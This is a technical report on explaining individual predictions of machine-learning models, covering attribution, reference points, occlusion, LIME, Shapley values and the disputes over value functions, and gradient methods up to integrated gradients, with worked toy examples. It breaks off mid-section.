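# Explaining the predictions of deep networks, LSTMs and kernel machines: theory and comparative evaluation

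## What it means to explain one prediction

A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers so that the formula's outputs fit a collection of examples. The trained model turns each new input into a score. For example, it might turn a patient's measurements into a risk of death, or the pixels of a photograph into the strength of the evidence that it shows a boat. The score alone doesn't show why the model produced it. In one widespread technical sense, explaining a prediction means dividing its score among the parts of the input, so that a reader can see how much came from the patient's age and how much from their blood pressure.

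Even an accurate model's predictions can need explaining. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model that predicted death from pneumonia and gave a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. These patients did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept their death rate low. Tests on held-out patients could not expose the fault, because the asthmatic patients among them had also been treated aggressively. A breakdown of one asthmatic patient's score would have shown that asthma lowered the predicted risk, giving a doctor reason to object.

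### The model as a function

Much of the theory requires few assumptions about the model. *Toward Interpretable Machine Learning* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) treats the model as a function f that takes d numbers, the features x1 to xd, and returns a single number, the score. A classifier compares that score with a threshold or with the scores of other classes.

This report often refers to three kinds of model. A rectifier network is a layered neural network in which each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. An LSTM (long short-term memory) network reads a sequence, such as a sentence, one step at a time and uses gates to control what its memory cells store. A kernel machine measures the input's similarity to each training point and outputs a weighted sum of these similarities.

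*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, a survey published in the *Proceedings of the IEEE* in 2021, describes four families of explanation methods, connects them to mathematical theory and compares three methods on image networks. Samek and colleagues, who wrote it, call their point of view "slightly biased" and say they often draw on their own work.

The survey's authors have a stake in one of the three methods, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the layers of a network. Four of the five, with two others, introduced it in Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions*. Bach is the earlier name of Sebastian Lapuschkin, one of the four, whose publication list at Fraunhofer HHI, a research institute in Berlin, includes the paper. The Fraunhofer Society and the Technical University of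 Berlin also applied for patents. The same four researchers are among the five inventors on the US application, Bach, Binder and colleagues' *Relevance Score Assignment for Artificial Neural Networks* (2018), and the European patent, *Relevance Score Assignment for Artificial Neural Network* (2021), took effect the year the survey came out. Fraunhofer HHI overstates LRP's novelty in *Horses, Airplanes and the Question of What Explainable AI Actually Explains*, which presents it as the first systematic method for explaining the decisions of neural networks. Three of the survey's own authors, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, credit Landecker and colleagues with a propagation method for hierarchical networks. None of this makes the survey's results wrong, but a comparison in which LRP does well needs support from researchers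 with no stake in the method.

### One prediction from a finished model

Explaining one prediction means showing how the features of a particular input affected the model's output. To describe the whole model instead, Montavon and colleagues present activation maximization, which searches for the input that gives a class its highest score, usually with a penalty that keeps the search away from extreme inputs. The result is a prototype of the class, which for images is often a mostly grey picture with a few edges and patches of colour. Samek and colleagues mention an image classifier whose prototype of a dumbbell included an arm, a sign that the class score responded to arms as well as dumbbells. But a prototype of good health is little use to a patient on the border between healthy and ill, who needs to know which of their own measurements raised the score and which lowered it.

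Montavon and colleagues also limit their aim to what they call a functional understanding, an account of how the output depends on the input, and leave the network's internal representations aside. An explanation of this kind can be correct without showing how the network computes its output.

Explaining one prediction also takes the model as given, which some researchers think is a mistake. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explaining opaque models is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could do serious harm, and that courts and hospitals should instead use models that people can read. The standard example of a readable model is a linear one, whose score is a weighted sum of the features. Lipton doubts that a simple form is enough to make a model readable. A linear model with many features, or a very deep decision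 tree, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. A linear model's weights can also mislead. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age and immune deficiency.

Rudin's advice is more useful to people who can still choose their model than to those who must find out what an existing model relies on. In the second case, as Samek and colleagues point out, a readable substitute would have to match the original on every possible input and its perturbations, which is difficult for a model with a deliberately restricted form. Where the two models differ, an explanation of the substitute does not explain the original.

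### Attribution, reference point and completeness

Samek and colleagues illustrate the basic calculation with concrete. A small two-layer neural network estimates the compressive strength of a concrete sample from its ingredients and its age, and for one sample it predicts a low strength. To find out why, they approximate the network by a straight-line function around a nearby comparison input r. Each feature i then receives the score

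R_i = (slope of f along feature i, measured at r) × (x_i − r_i)

A feature gets a large score only if its value differs from the one in r and the output is sensitive to it. In this sample, low cement content and below-average age account for the low predicted strength, while a large quantity of blast furnace slag partly compensates. If strength rises with cement, the slope is positive. The sample has less cement than r, so the difference is negative, and cement's score, the product of the two, is also negative. These scores are useful only to a reader who knows what the features are. Most readers understand cement and age, but "superplasticizer" is familiar mainly to specialists.

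Such a list of scores, one per input feature, is called an attribution. For an image or a text, it usually appears as a heatmap over the pixels or words. In the survey's heatmaps, red marks evidence for the prediction and blue marks evidence against it.

The comparison input r is the reference point, which many papers call the baseline. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define attributions relative to a baseline, because people who blame an outcome on a cause implicitly compare it with what would have happened without that cause. They suggest a black image for object recognition and a vector of zeros for text. Bach and colleagues instead look for a root point, where the output is exactly zero, because a classifier with its threshold at zero is maximally uncertain there. A black image meets both criteria if it scores zero, but an input that represents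 absence need not score zero in general. For concrete, absence hardly makes sense as a baseline, since a sample with no cement, no water and no age is not concrete. An ordinary mix is a more natural comparison, and the scores can then be used to explain why this sample is weaker than an ordinary one.

Many methods also require the scores to add up:

R_1 + R_2 + … + R_d = f(x) − f(r)

This property is called completeness, or efficiency in the game-theory literature on Shapley values and conservation in the literature on LRP. Sundararajan and colleagues value it most when the number itself matters, as when a model sets an insurance premium and the applicant wants the whole amount accounted for. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) still defines the baseline as an uninformative input with a score near zero, and defines completeness by the same sum. The straight-line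 calculation satisfies completeness exactly when f is linear, but leaves part of the difference unexplained when f curves between r and x.

Completeness is a weak constraint on its own, as Bach and colleagues showed with a linear classifier. For example, f = x1 − x2 has an output of 4 at the input (6, 2), with the reference point at (0, 0). The obvious attribution is 6 for x1 and −2 for x2. Dividing the 4 in proportion to the size of each term instead gives 3 to x1 and 1 to x2. Both attributions add up to 4, but the second makes x2 appear to raise the score when it actually lowers it. For any input, this second rule gives every feature the sign of the output. Choosing between attributions therefore requires another criterion besides completeness, and the methods differ mainly in which one they add.

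### Why deep networks are harder

A linear function can approximate a network with two layers and a few inputs fairly well. Samek and colleagues give three reasons why this approximation tends to fail for deep networks.

Some units in a deep network are local, responding to only a few inputs, while others are active over a wide range. The score combines both. Between x and a reference point, the local units switch off, and the function bends where they do. A linear approximation has only one slope per feature, so it cannot follow the function on both sides of the bend.

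Slopes can also change much faster than the output. Samek and colleagues fed consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell to VGG-16, a widely used image network, and tracked its score for "barbell". The gradient, the list of slopes for all the features, fluctuated far more from frame to frame than the score did, so an explanation built directly on that gradient would also be noisy.

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) named this effect shattered gradients in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*. They built networks that map one number to another, with 200 rectifier units in each hidden layer and random starting weights, and computed the slope at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, neighbouring inputs had similar slopes. With 24 layers, the slopes resembled white noise, so knowing the slope at one input barely helped to predict the slope at the next.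 They explain the difference by showing that, in a fully connected network without shortcuts between layers, the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs is 1/2^L for a unit L layers below the output, which is less than one in a thousand at ten layers.

That result is narrower than the survey's brief mention of it suggests. It describes networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. It also depends on the architecture. Residual networks have skip connections, which carry a layer's input forward past the layer, and with suitable rescaling their correlations shrink only with the square root of the depth. The theory predicts a correlation of 0.7 or 0.1 for a 100-layer residual network, depending on the rescaling. The barbell example shows that gradients can still be noisy after training, but it uses VGG-16, which has no skip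 connections. The case against relying on a single gradient is therefore weaker for residual networks.

The last difficulty is finding a suitable reference point. The straight-line formula works best when r is close to x, but for an image network the nearest point with a very different output may be an adversarial example, an image that looks the same as the original but has tiny changes that alter the score drastically. This happens easily in high dimensions, because tiny changes to each of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 image can add up to a large change in the output. An attribution measured from such a point would divide the score among differences that nobody can see. A black image avoids this problem, but it is so far from x that a straight line is unlikely to fit the function between them.

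### A network with two inputs

Depth and noise are not the only sources of trouble. The question of what contributed to a prediction can be unclear even when every number in the network is visible. The example network has two inputs and three rectifier units:

h1 = max(0, x1)

h2 = max(0, x1 − x2)

f = max(0, h1 − h2)

At the input x = (3, 2), the hidden units give h1 = 3 and h2 = 1, so the output is f = 2.

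For non-negative inputs, the network returns the smaller of x1 and x2. If x1 is no larger than x2, then h2 is zero and the output is x1. If x1 is larger, the output is x1 − (x1 − x2), which is x2. For example, if x1 is the number of left shoes in a shop and x2 is the number of right shoes, then f is the number of pairs.

A shop with three left shoes (x1) and two right shoes (x2) has two pairs, and the credit for them can be divided between the inputs in more than one way. Another right shoe would make a third pair, while another left shoe would change nothing, which supports giving all the credit to x2. But without any left shoes there would be no pairs either, which supports giving x1 and x2 equal credit. Completeness requires only that the scores add up to 2, the change in output from the reference point (0, 0), so it allows both (0, 2) and (1, 1).

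Sundararajan and colleagues considered the same function, the minimum of two numbers, at the input (1, 3). Their own method attributed the entire output to the smaller input, while another established method split it equally between the two. They still called it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result.

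## Contribution as the effect of removing a feature

The most direct way to measure a feature's contribution is to remove the feature and see how much the output falls. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so removal methods replace it with something else, such as a zero, an average value or a grey patch. They differ in the replacement they use and in how many combinations of features they remove.

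### Occlusion

Occlusion removes one feature, or one patch of an image, at a time:

R_i = f(x) − f(x ⊙ (1 − m_i))

The mask m_i has ones on the part to remove and zeros elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, so the formula sets the removed part to zero. A common version for images slides a grey square across the picture and gives each pixel the average fall in output over all the square's positions that cover it. The grey square can create visual artefacts, and Samek and colleagues mention filling the removed part with content from a generative model instead.

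In the example network, x = (3, 2) and f = 2. Setting x1 to zero makes h1 and h2 both zero, so the output falls to 0. Setting x2 to zero makes h1 and h2 both 3, so they cancel and the output again falls to 0. Occlusion therefore gives the scores (2, 2), which add up to 4, twice the output. In the shoe shop, removing all the left shoes loses the same two pairs as removing all the right shoes, so occlusion counts those pairs twice.

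Removing one feature at a time can also account for too little of the output. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, discuss the function max(x1, x2) at the point (1, 2). Setting x1 to zero changes nothing, and setting x2 to zero lowers the output from 2 to 1, so the occlusion scores are (0, 1) and sum to only half of the output. Yet x1 does matter when x2 is zero, because it then raises the output from 0 to 1.

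### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) imitates the model near x with a linear function and reads the scores off its coefficients. It draws inputs ξ from a distribution around x, runs the model on each of them, and chooses the coefficients w_1 to w_d that minimize

the average over ξ of [f(ξ) − (w_1 ξ_1 + … + w_d ξ_d)]²

Feature i then receives the score R_i = w_i x_i. LIME uses only the model's outputs, so it avoids some of the problems caused by noisy gradients. It can also limit the number of non-zero coefficients, or represent the input with simpler features than the model uses, such as a few image segments instead of thousands of pixels.

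The result depends on which inputs count as near. If every ξ lies close to (3, 2), the example network returns x2 there, so the coefficients (0, 1) fit perfectly and the scores are (0, 2). Gevaert and Saeys describe a version of LIME for tabular data that generates its inputs by replacing subsets of the features with baseline values. With zeros as the baseline and equal weight on the four possible inputs, (0, 0), (3, 0), (0, 2) and (3, 2), minimizing the same loss gives scores of (2/3, 2/3).

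### Shapley values

Occlusion removes a feature only from the complete input. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a team's earnings among its players, also accounts for what a feature adds when others are missing. It is computed from a value function v, where v(S) is the model's output when only the features in the set S are known. For the example network, with missing features set to zero, v is 2 when both inputs are known and 0 otherwise.

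Suppose the features arrive one at a time, and each receives the change in v that its arrival causes. The Shapley value is the average of this change over all possible orders:

φ_i = sum over all sets S without i of [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The last bracket is what feature i adds to the set S. The fraction in front is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The features before i can be arranged in |S|! ways and those after it in (d − |S| − 1)! ways, and the product of these counts is divided by d!, the number of possible orders.

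The two features in the example network can be added in either order. In both orders, the first feature leaves the output unchanged and the second raises it by 2, so the Shapley values are (1, 1). Within any single order, the changes sum to the whole rise in output, so their averages across orders do too. Occlusion scores every feature as if it were added last, which is why its scores can sum to too much or too little. For the larger-of-two function at (1, 2), the Shapley values are (0.5, 1.5), which sum to the whole output of 2.

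Shapley also proved that his rule is the only one that satisfies four axioms for every value function with v(∅) = 0. Subtracting the constant v(∅) from any value function makes it meet this condition. Efficiency is completeness applied to v. Symmetry requires equal scores for two features that add the same amount to every set containing neither. The null-player axiom requires a score of zero for a feature that never changes v. Linearity requires the scores for a weighted sum of value functions to be the same weighted sum of the scores for each function.

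*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) outlines the proof, which uses simple value functions called unanimity games. A unanimity game has value 1 if all members of some set T are present and 0 otherwise. Features outside T never change the value, so they get zero. The members of T are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency give each of them 1/|T|. Every value function is a weighted sum of unanimity games in exactly one way, so linearity determines all its scores. The value function of the example network is twice the unanimity game for x1 and x2, so each input gets 2 × 1/2 = 1.

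With d features there are 2^d sets to evaluate, which is rarely feasible beyond about 20 features. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, estimates the scores from a sample of sets by a regression similar to LIME's. It minimizes

the sum over S of k(S) × [v(S) − φ_0 − (sum of φ_i for i in S)]²

with the weights k(S) = (d − 1) / [C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|)], where C(d, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. With ten features, a set of one or nine features has a weight of 0.1 and a set of five has a weight of about 0.0014. For the empty set and the full set the weight is infinite, so the fit has to match v exactly at both, and this enforces completeness. If the regression includes every set, its solution is exactly the Shapley value. In the example network, the two exact matches require φ_0 = 0 and φ_1 + φ_2 = 2, and (1, 1) is then the best fit to the two sets that remain.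 LIME's loss, with equal weights and no such constraints, gave (2/3, 2/3) on the same four inputs.

### What the uniqueness theorem assumes

Advocates of Shapley values often cite the theorem as the reason to use them. How strongly it supports that choice depends on its premises, some of which are easier to accept than others.

Efficiency makes sense when there is a total to divide. A doctor who wants to know how a patient's risk score would change without one blood test is not dividing a total, and occlusion answers that question directly. Game theory also offers the Banzhaf value, an alternative which averages what a feature adds over all sets of the other features, with equal weight. With three or more features, Banzhaf values need not add up to the change in output. Gevaert and Saeys describe the axiom that singles out the Banzhaf value in place of efficiency: if two features merge into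 one, the merged feature's score must equal the sum of their separate scores.

Symmetry is not made redundant by Lundberg and Lee's axioms, although they claimed it was. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives a counterexample that uses one fixed order of arrival. For the product of three inputs that all equal 1, this rule gives essentially all the credit to the input that arrives last, yet it satisfies Lundberg and Lee's axioms. In the example network, the two fixed orders give (0, 2) and (2, 0), and only symmetry selects (1, 1).

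However, the axiom applies to v, which records only whether each feature is present. Removing x1 takes away all three left shoes at once, so v doesn't show that one was spare and would be the same with two left shoes or two hundred. An attribution that gives x1 less credit because of the spare shoe has to use inputs between zero and x, which v leaves out.

Linearity extends the result from unanimity games to all other value functions. It is also useful in practice for models that average many parts, such as forests of decision trees, because it makes a forest's scores the averages of its trees' scores.

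The theorem's biggest assumption, made before any of the axioms, is that v is given. A trained model supplies only f, which needs all its inputs. Each way of filling in missing inputs produces a different v, with its own unique Shapley values. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that this variety makes the uniqueness result "meaningless". That goes a little too far, since the theorem does determine how to average once someone has chosen v, though it doesn't help with that choice.

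### A feature and its exact copy

Three value functions are in common use. Zero replacement sets the missing features to zero, or more generally to their values at a fixed reference point. The interventional value function, also known as the marginal one, fills them in from randomly drawn rows of the data, whatever the known features are, and averages the outputs:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

The conditional value function averages only over cases that agree with x on the known features:

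v(S) = E[f(X) given X_S = x_S]

If the features are independent, the interventional and conditional functions agree. When features are strongly related, they can give very different scores, as a small example from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, shows. The model is f = x1. It has a second input, x2, which it ignores and which is always an exact copy of x1. Both are 0 or 1 with equal probability. At the input (1, 1), the three value functions and their Shapley values are:

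| Value function | Nothing known | Only x1 known | Only x2 known | Both known | Scores for (x1, x2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero replacement | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| Interventional | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | (1/2, 0) |
| Conditional | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (1/4, 1/4) |

Zero replacement and the interventional function both give x1 all the credit. Their totals differ only because zero replacement compares the output with zero, while the interventional function compares it with the average output of 1/2. The conditional function splits the credit equally between x1 and x2, because knowing x2 is enough to know x1 and therefore the output.

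This result is consistent with the null-player axiom. Although f never uses x2, learning x2 before any other feature raises the conditional value function v from 1/2 to 1, so x2 is not a null player. The axiom is a guarantee about v, but users are likely to read it as a guarantee about f.

### The dispute over the value function

Lundberg and Lee defined v as the conditional expectation. Because this is hard to compute, they assumed independent features and approximated it with the interventional average. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional average is itself the right quantity, and that efforts to bring it closer to the conditional expectation make it worse.

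Their argument separates the features of a real object from the program's inputs. In a real person, age may affect blood pressure, or a third factor may affect both. In the program, anyone can set each input independently of the rest, and the inputs cause the output. To find the effect of setting one input, one should leave the others with their usual joint distribution, as the interventional average does. Conditioning on one input also shifts the others, so it mixes their effects into the score.

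Janzing and colleagues support this with linear models, for which they take the true contribution of feature j to be its coefficient times the difference between x_j and its mean. The interventional scores were close to this value in simulated data and in smartphone motion data, while the conditional scores often were not. But for a linear model this value is the interventional Shapley value, so the experiments can't show which choice is right, only how far apart the two can be.

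Sundararajan and Najmi object to the conditional choice on other grounds. If v(S) is the average output over training rows that match x on the features in S, a patient whose every measurement is unique in the data matches only their own row. Whichever feature is added first then gets all the credit, so all the features end up with equal scores, whatever the model does. They also trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten features of 442 patients. The model did not use seven of the features, yet the conditional method gave all seven non-zero scores. Averaging over similar rows as well as identical ones makes the scores less sensitive to small changes in the data, but nobody knows how similar the rows should be. Better estimates of the conditional distribution could ease the problem with unique values, but unused features would still get credit even with perfect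 estimates, as the copied feature shows.

They also report that linearity fails, but this result depends on their setup. They score each of two functions on its own single input, then score the sum of the functions on both inputs. If both inputs are available when scoring each function and the sum, the conditional average of the sum is the sum of the conditional averages, so linearity holds.

Sundararajan and Najmi prefer replacing a removed feature with a fixed baseline value, and they prove a uniqueness theorem about f itself. The theorem requires linearity, symmetry and zero credit for unused inputs. It also requires that changing a feature's units leaves the scores unchanged and that, if f increases with a feature, raising that feature's value never lowers its score. The baseline can be chosen to suit the question. For example, an explanation of what a rejected loan applicant could change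 can use a baseline with the applicant's own age, so that age gets no score. The same paper proves a parallel theorem for integrated gradients, which replaces the condition on rising values with one about proportional shares. Users must therefore decide which of these two conditions they want, and they must still choose a baseline.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) give the main defence of the conditional choice in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. Zero replacement and the interventional function both run the model on inputs that may never occur. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives a census example in which a person who has never married has the relationship "husband". Training puts little constraint on the model's output for such a person, but the scores still depend on that output.

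Frye and colleagues tested the consequences on 10,000 artificial data points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, every feature was a noisy reading of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In the remaining 1%, the outliers, the first five features reflected the opposite value. A model separated the two groups perfectly, and an explanation of an outlier counted as correct if those five features got the five highest scores. Interventional explanations were wrong a quarter of the time with very little noise and two thirds of the time with the most noise. Conditional explanations were wrong far less often. The interventional scores were distorted because filling in features from other rows created new outliers. Frye and colleagues knew the exact distribution of the data and could sample from it, which gave the conditional method an advantage it lacks in practice.

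They also show how a model's reliance on a feature can be hidden. They trained a network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then adjusted it to depend less on the input for sex. The adjusted network made the same predictions as the original on 98.5% of the data, but its interventional score for sex was zero. The conditional scores were similar for both networks. The copied feature shows why, since the models f = x1 and g = x2 give identical outputs on all possible data, but the interventional function gives all the credit to x1 in f and to x2 in g. The conditional function gives both models the same explanation.

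Sundararajan and Najmi also appeal to fairness, but they worry about the opposite mistake. An auditor who has made sure that a model doesn't use sex may see a conditional score for it and wrongly conclude that the model does. Both concerns are sound, but they call for different scores. The interventional score can show whether the model reads the input for sex, and the conditional score can show whether knowing a person's sex helps to predict the model's output. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) reaches much the same view, that neither score is right in general and the choice should depend on the application.

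*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) instead measures the effect of changing the feature in the world, including how that change affects the other features. The resulting scores depend on why the features are related. They equal the interventional scores if a hidden common cause links two features, and the conditional scores if the two features affect each other in a cycle. This makes the choice less arbitrary for users who know the causal structure of their data, but many do not.

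### Removal rules as ways of splitting a function

Gevaert and Saeys put these choices into one framework, which covers occlusion, LIME on tabular data, Shapley values and many other methods. A removal operator turns f into a new function that no longer depends on the removed features, and leaves f unchanged when it removes nothing. With two inputs, any such operator splits f into four parts:

g_0 = f with both inputs removed

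g_1 = (f with x2 removed) − g_0

g_2 = (f with x1 removed) − g_0

g_12 = f − g_0 − g_1 − g_2

Here g_0 is a constant, g_1 depends only on x1, g_2 depends only on x2, and g_12 is the interaction, the joint effect of the inputs beyond their separate effects. The same subtraction works for any number of features. Gevaert and Saeys prove that every way of writing f as a sum of such parts comes from applying this subtraction to a removal rule. That rule removes a feature by dropping every part that involves it. Each removal rule therefore corresponds to exactly one way of splitting the function, and choosing a value function means deciding what counts as a separate effect or an interaction.

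This also explains the numbers for the example network. With zero replacement and non-negative inputs, g_0, g_1 and g_2 are all zero, so the whole output of 2 comes from the interaction. Occlusion gives each feature the full value of every part that involves it, giving (2, 2). The Shapley value divides each part equally among the features in it, giving (1, 1). Other methods give the interaction its own score.

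For the copied feature, the interventional rule gives the obvious split, with everything that varies in g_1. Under the conditional rule, if x1 and x2 are identical and normally distributed with mean 0, the four parts are 0, x1, x2 and −x1. They add up to x2, which equals x1 on all the data. The conditional rule therefore assigns x2 a separate effect even though the model ignores x2, and a negative interaction cancels that effect. Dividing the interaction equally between the two features leaves each with x1/2, the same equal split as before.

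Gevaert and Saeys call a split minimal if it contains no unnecessary parts, and the conditional split is not minimal. They don't count this as a refutation, because a user may want to give x2 some credit for its indirect connection to the output, and they define properties for f to tell users what a method guarantees. This also seems the right way to treat the copied feature, which shows that conditional scores don't describe which inputs a formula uses. Defenders of these scores accept that limitation.

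### Choosing a value function since 2025

Recent papers disagree even about which version is usual. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard, while *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) calls the interventional one the most common. Software packages also differ. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program for tree models, default to the interventional function. The same paper works with conditional values but says it would be wrong to present them as the only defensible choice. The package described in *shapr* (2025) specializes in conditional values, on the grounds that interventional ones mislead when features depend strongly on each other.

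*cc-Shapley* (2026) points out that conditional scores can mislead anyone who uses them to learn about the world, because they can reflect spurious associations even with only two features. One source is collider bias, in which two unrelated causes of the same effect become associated once the effect is known. For example, if either a burst pipe or heavy rain can flood a cellar, then learning that it didn't rain makes a burst pipe more likely in a flooded cellar, although rain does not affect pipes. Conditional scores can therefore be true to the data without being true to the process that produced it. The paper argues that correcting them takes causal knowledge, which the data alone cannot supply.

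Other removal rules are designed for a particular kind of model. In *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods*, Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet (2025) apply Gevaert and Saeys's result to kernel machines whose similarity measure is a product of one factor per feature. To remove a feature, they replace its factor with 1. This needs no baseline, background data or estimate of a distribution, and it allows fast, exact computation of the Shapley values. But it is still a choice about what absence means. In the common Gaussian kernel, a factor equals 1 when the input and a training point have the same value for that feature, so a removed feature counts as matching every training point at once. Unless the training points all share that value, no real input could do this, and v is then the output of an altered formula instead of the model's output for any possible input.

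## Contribution as slope times distance: gradients and integrated gradients

Removal methods compare the output with and without a feature, so their results depend on what takes the missing feature's place. Gradient methods instead use the model's slopes, which measure how fast the output changes with each input but not how much each input contributes to it. A single backward pass through a network gives the slopes for every input, even for an image with thousands of pixels.

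### Sensitivity and contribution

Sensitivity is how much the output would change if a feature changed, whereas contribution is how much the feature's current value adds to the output. For f = 5x1 + x2 at the input (0, 10), the output is five times as sensitive to x1 as to x2, but the entire output of 10 comes from x2 because x1 is zero.

Montavon and colleagues describe sensitivity analysis, a common method that scores each feature by the square of its slope at x. These scores add up to the squared length of the gradient, not to the output. For a network that detects cars, the scores show which pixels would make the image more or less like a car if they changed, but not which pixels make it look like a car now.

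Multiplying each slope by the feature's distance from the reference point r turns sensitivity into contribution, as in the concrete example. The resulting scores are the first-order terms of a Taylor expansion:

f(x) = f(r) + sum over i of [slope along i at r] × (x_i − r_i) + ½ × sum over i and j of [second derivative for i and j at r] × (x_i − r_i)(x_j − r_j) + …

Each first-order term involves one feature, so it can serve as that feature's score. Taylor attribution drops the later terms, which describe curvature and the joint effects of several features. For f = x1 × x2 at (1, 1), with r = (0, 0), both slopes at r are zero, so both features score zero. The entire output of 1 is in the second-order terms. We can tell from the sum of the scores that something is missing, but not which features it belongs to.

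A popular shortcut, gradient times input, measures the slopes at x and uses zero as the reference point:

R_i = x_i × [slope along i at x]

For x1 × x2 this gives (1, 1), which adds up to twice the output. But the shortcut is exact for rectifier networks whose units add no constants (biases) to their weighted sums. As Montavon and colleagues explain, doubling or halving the input of such a network doubles or halves its output, so the output follows a straight line from the origin to x. These networks are counterexamples to Sarpong and Commey's statement that gradient times input satisfies completeness only when f is linear. The example network, which also has no biases, returns x2 near (3, 2), so its slopes are (0, 1) and its scores (0, 2) add up to the output.

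### When one slope is not enough

Biases break this property. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat, or saturates. At x = 2, the correct score for x is 1, because x is the only feature and the output has risen by 1. Gradient times input gives a score of 0, because the slope at x = 2 is 0. Using the slope at the reference point 0 is also wrong, because multiplying that slope of 1 by the distance of 2 gives a score of 2. Saturation can therefore hide an important feature.

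SmoothGrad replaces the single slope with an average over random points around x:

smoothed slope along i = average over ε of [slope along i at x + ε]

The noise ε is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Sarpong and Commey show that this average is exactly the gradient of a blurred model, whose output at each point is the average of f when the same noise is added to that point. Some versions average the absolute values of the slopes, which loses the sign, so the equivalence no longer holds.

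SmoothGrad reduces the noise in shattered gradients, but it helps with saturation only if some of the random points fall on the other side of the bend. In the saturated example with σ = 1, about 16% of them fall below x = 1, so the smoothed slope is about 0.16. With σ = 0.25, practically none do, so the slope stays near zero. The result is still a sensitivity, and the values need not add up to the output.

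### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients (IG) averages the slopes along the straight line from r to x, then multiplies by the distance:

IG_i = (x_i − r_i) × ∫ from 0 to 1 of [slope along i at r + α(x − r)] dα

In the saturated example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average slope is 1/2 and the distance is 2, so IG gives the correct score of 1.

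To compute IG, one divides the line into m equal steps, finds the gradient at the end of each step, averages these gradients and multiplies by x − r. In the saturated example, five steps end at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The slope is 1 at the first two points and 0 at the rest, so the score is 0.8 instead of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum of the scores within 5% of its exact value, though an LSTM translation system took 100 to 1,000. They advise users to check the sum and add steps if the error is too large.

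The check works because IG satisfies completeness. Let g(α) = f(r + α(x − r)) be the output along the line. By the chain rule, its rate of change is

g′(α) = sum over i of (x_i − r_i) × [slope along i at r + α(x − r)]

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(r). Integrating the right side gives the sum of the IG scores. The kinks of a rectifier network don't affect this equality, provided the line doesn't run along them.

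Sundararajan and colleagues used IG to find a flaw in a chemistry network. Several atoms in one molecule received identical scores although they had different neighbours. The architecture did not fully combine the features of atoms with those of atom pairs, so atoms of the same type with the same numbers of bonds always contributed equally.

For a bias-free rectifier network, the slopes are the same all the way from zero to x, so IG from zero equals gradient times input and averages away no noise. Samek and colleagues therefore used a smoothed version in the experiments of their 2021 survey. It draws five random starting points r_s near zero, takes five steps from each towards x, and averages the results:

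R = (1/25) × sum over s and t from 1 to 5 of (x − r_s) ⊙ [gradient at r_s + ((t − 0.5)/5)(x − r_s)]

The output at these starting points is not exactly zero, but random noise hardly changes an image network's evidence for a class, so the scores still add up approximately. Five steps per line is well below the usual 20 to 300. The survey therefore tested a smoothed variant of IG that needs less computation, and a longer computation could give different results.

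### Did x1 contribute nothing?

In the example network, the line from (0, 0) to (3, 2) consists of the points (3α, 2α). At every point after the start, x1 is larger than x2, so the output is x2 and the slopes are (0, 1). IG therefore gives (0, 2), whereas occlusion gave (2, 2) and the Shapley value gave (1, 1).

In the shoe shop example, IG's path corresponds to stocking the shelves gradually, with three left shoes for every two right shoes, so there are spare left shoes at every stage. The attribution to x1 is zero because slightly more left shoes would never have made another pair along the way, even though the shop needs left shoes to make any pairs at all.

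The zero also disappears when the input changes slightly. At (2.01, 2) IG gives the whole output to x2, and at (2, 2.01) it gives it all to x1. The Shapley values with zero replacement stay close to (1, 1) at both points. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) prove in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that IG can fail to be Lipschitz continuous on rectifier networks, so the change in the scores can be arbitrarily large relative to the change in the input. They also prove that IG is Lipschitz continuous if the model's gradient is.

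### The axioms for IG

Sundararajan and colleagues based their case for IG on axioms because they distrusted experiments. When an explanation does badly in a test, the fault may lie with the method, the model or the unnatural inputs that the test creates. They proposed six requirements, and IG meets each of them where its integral exists:

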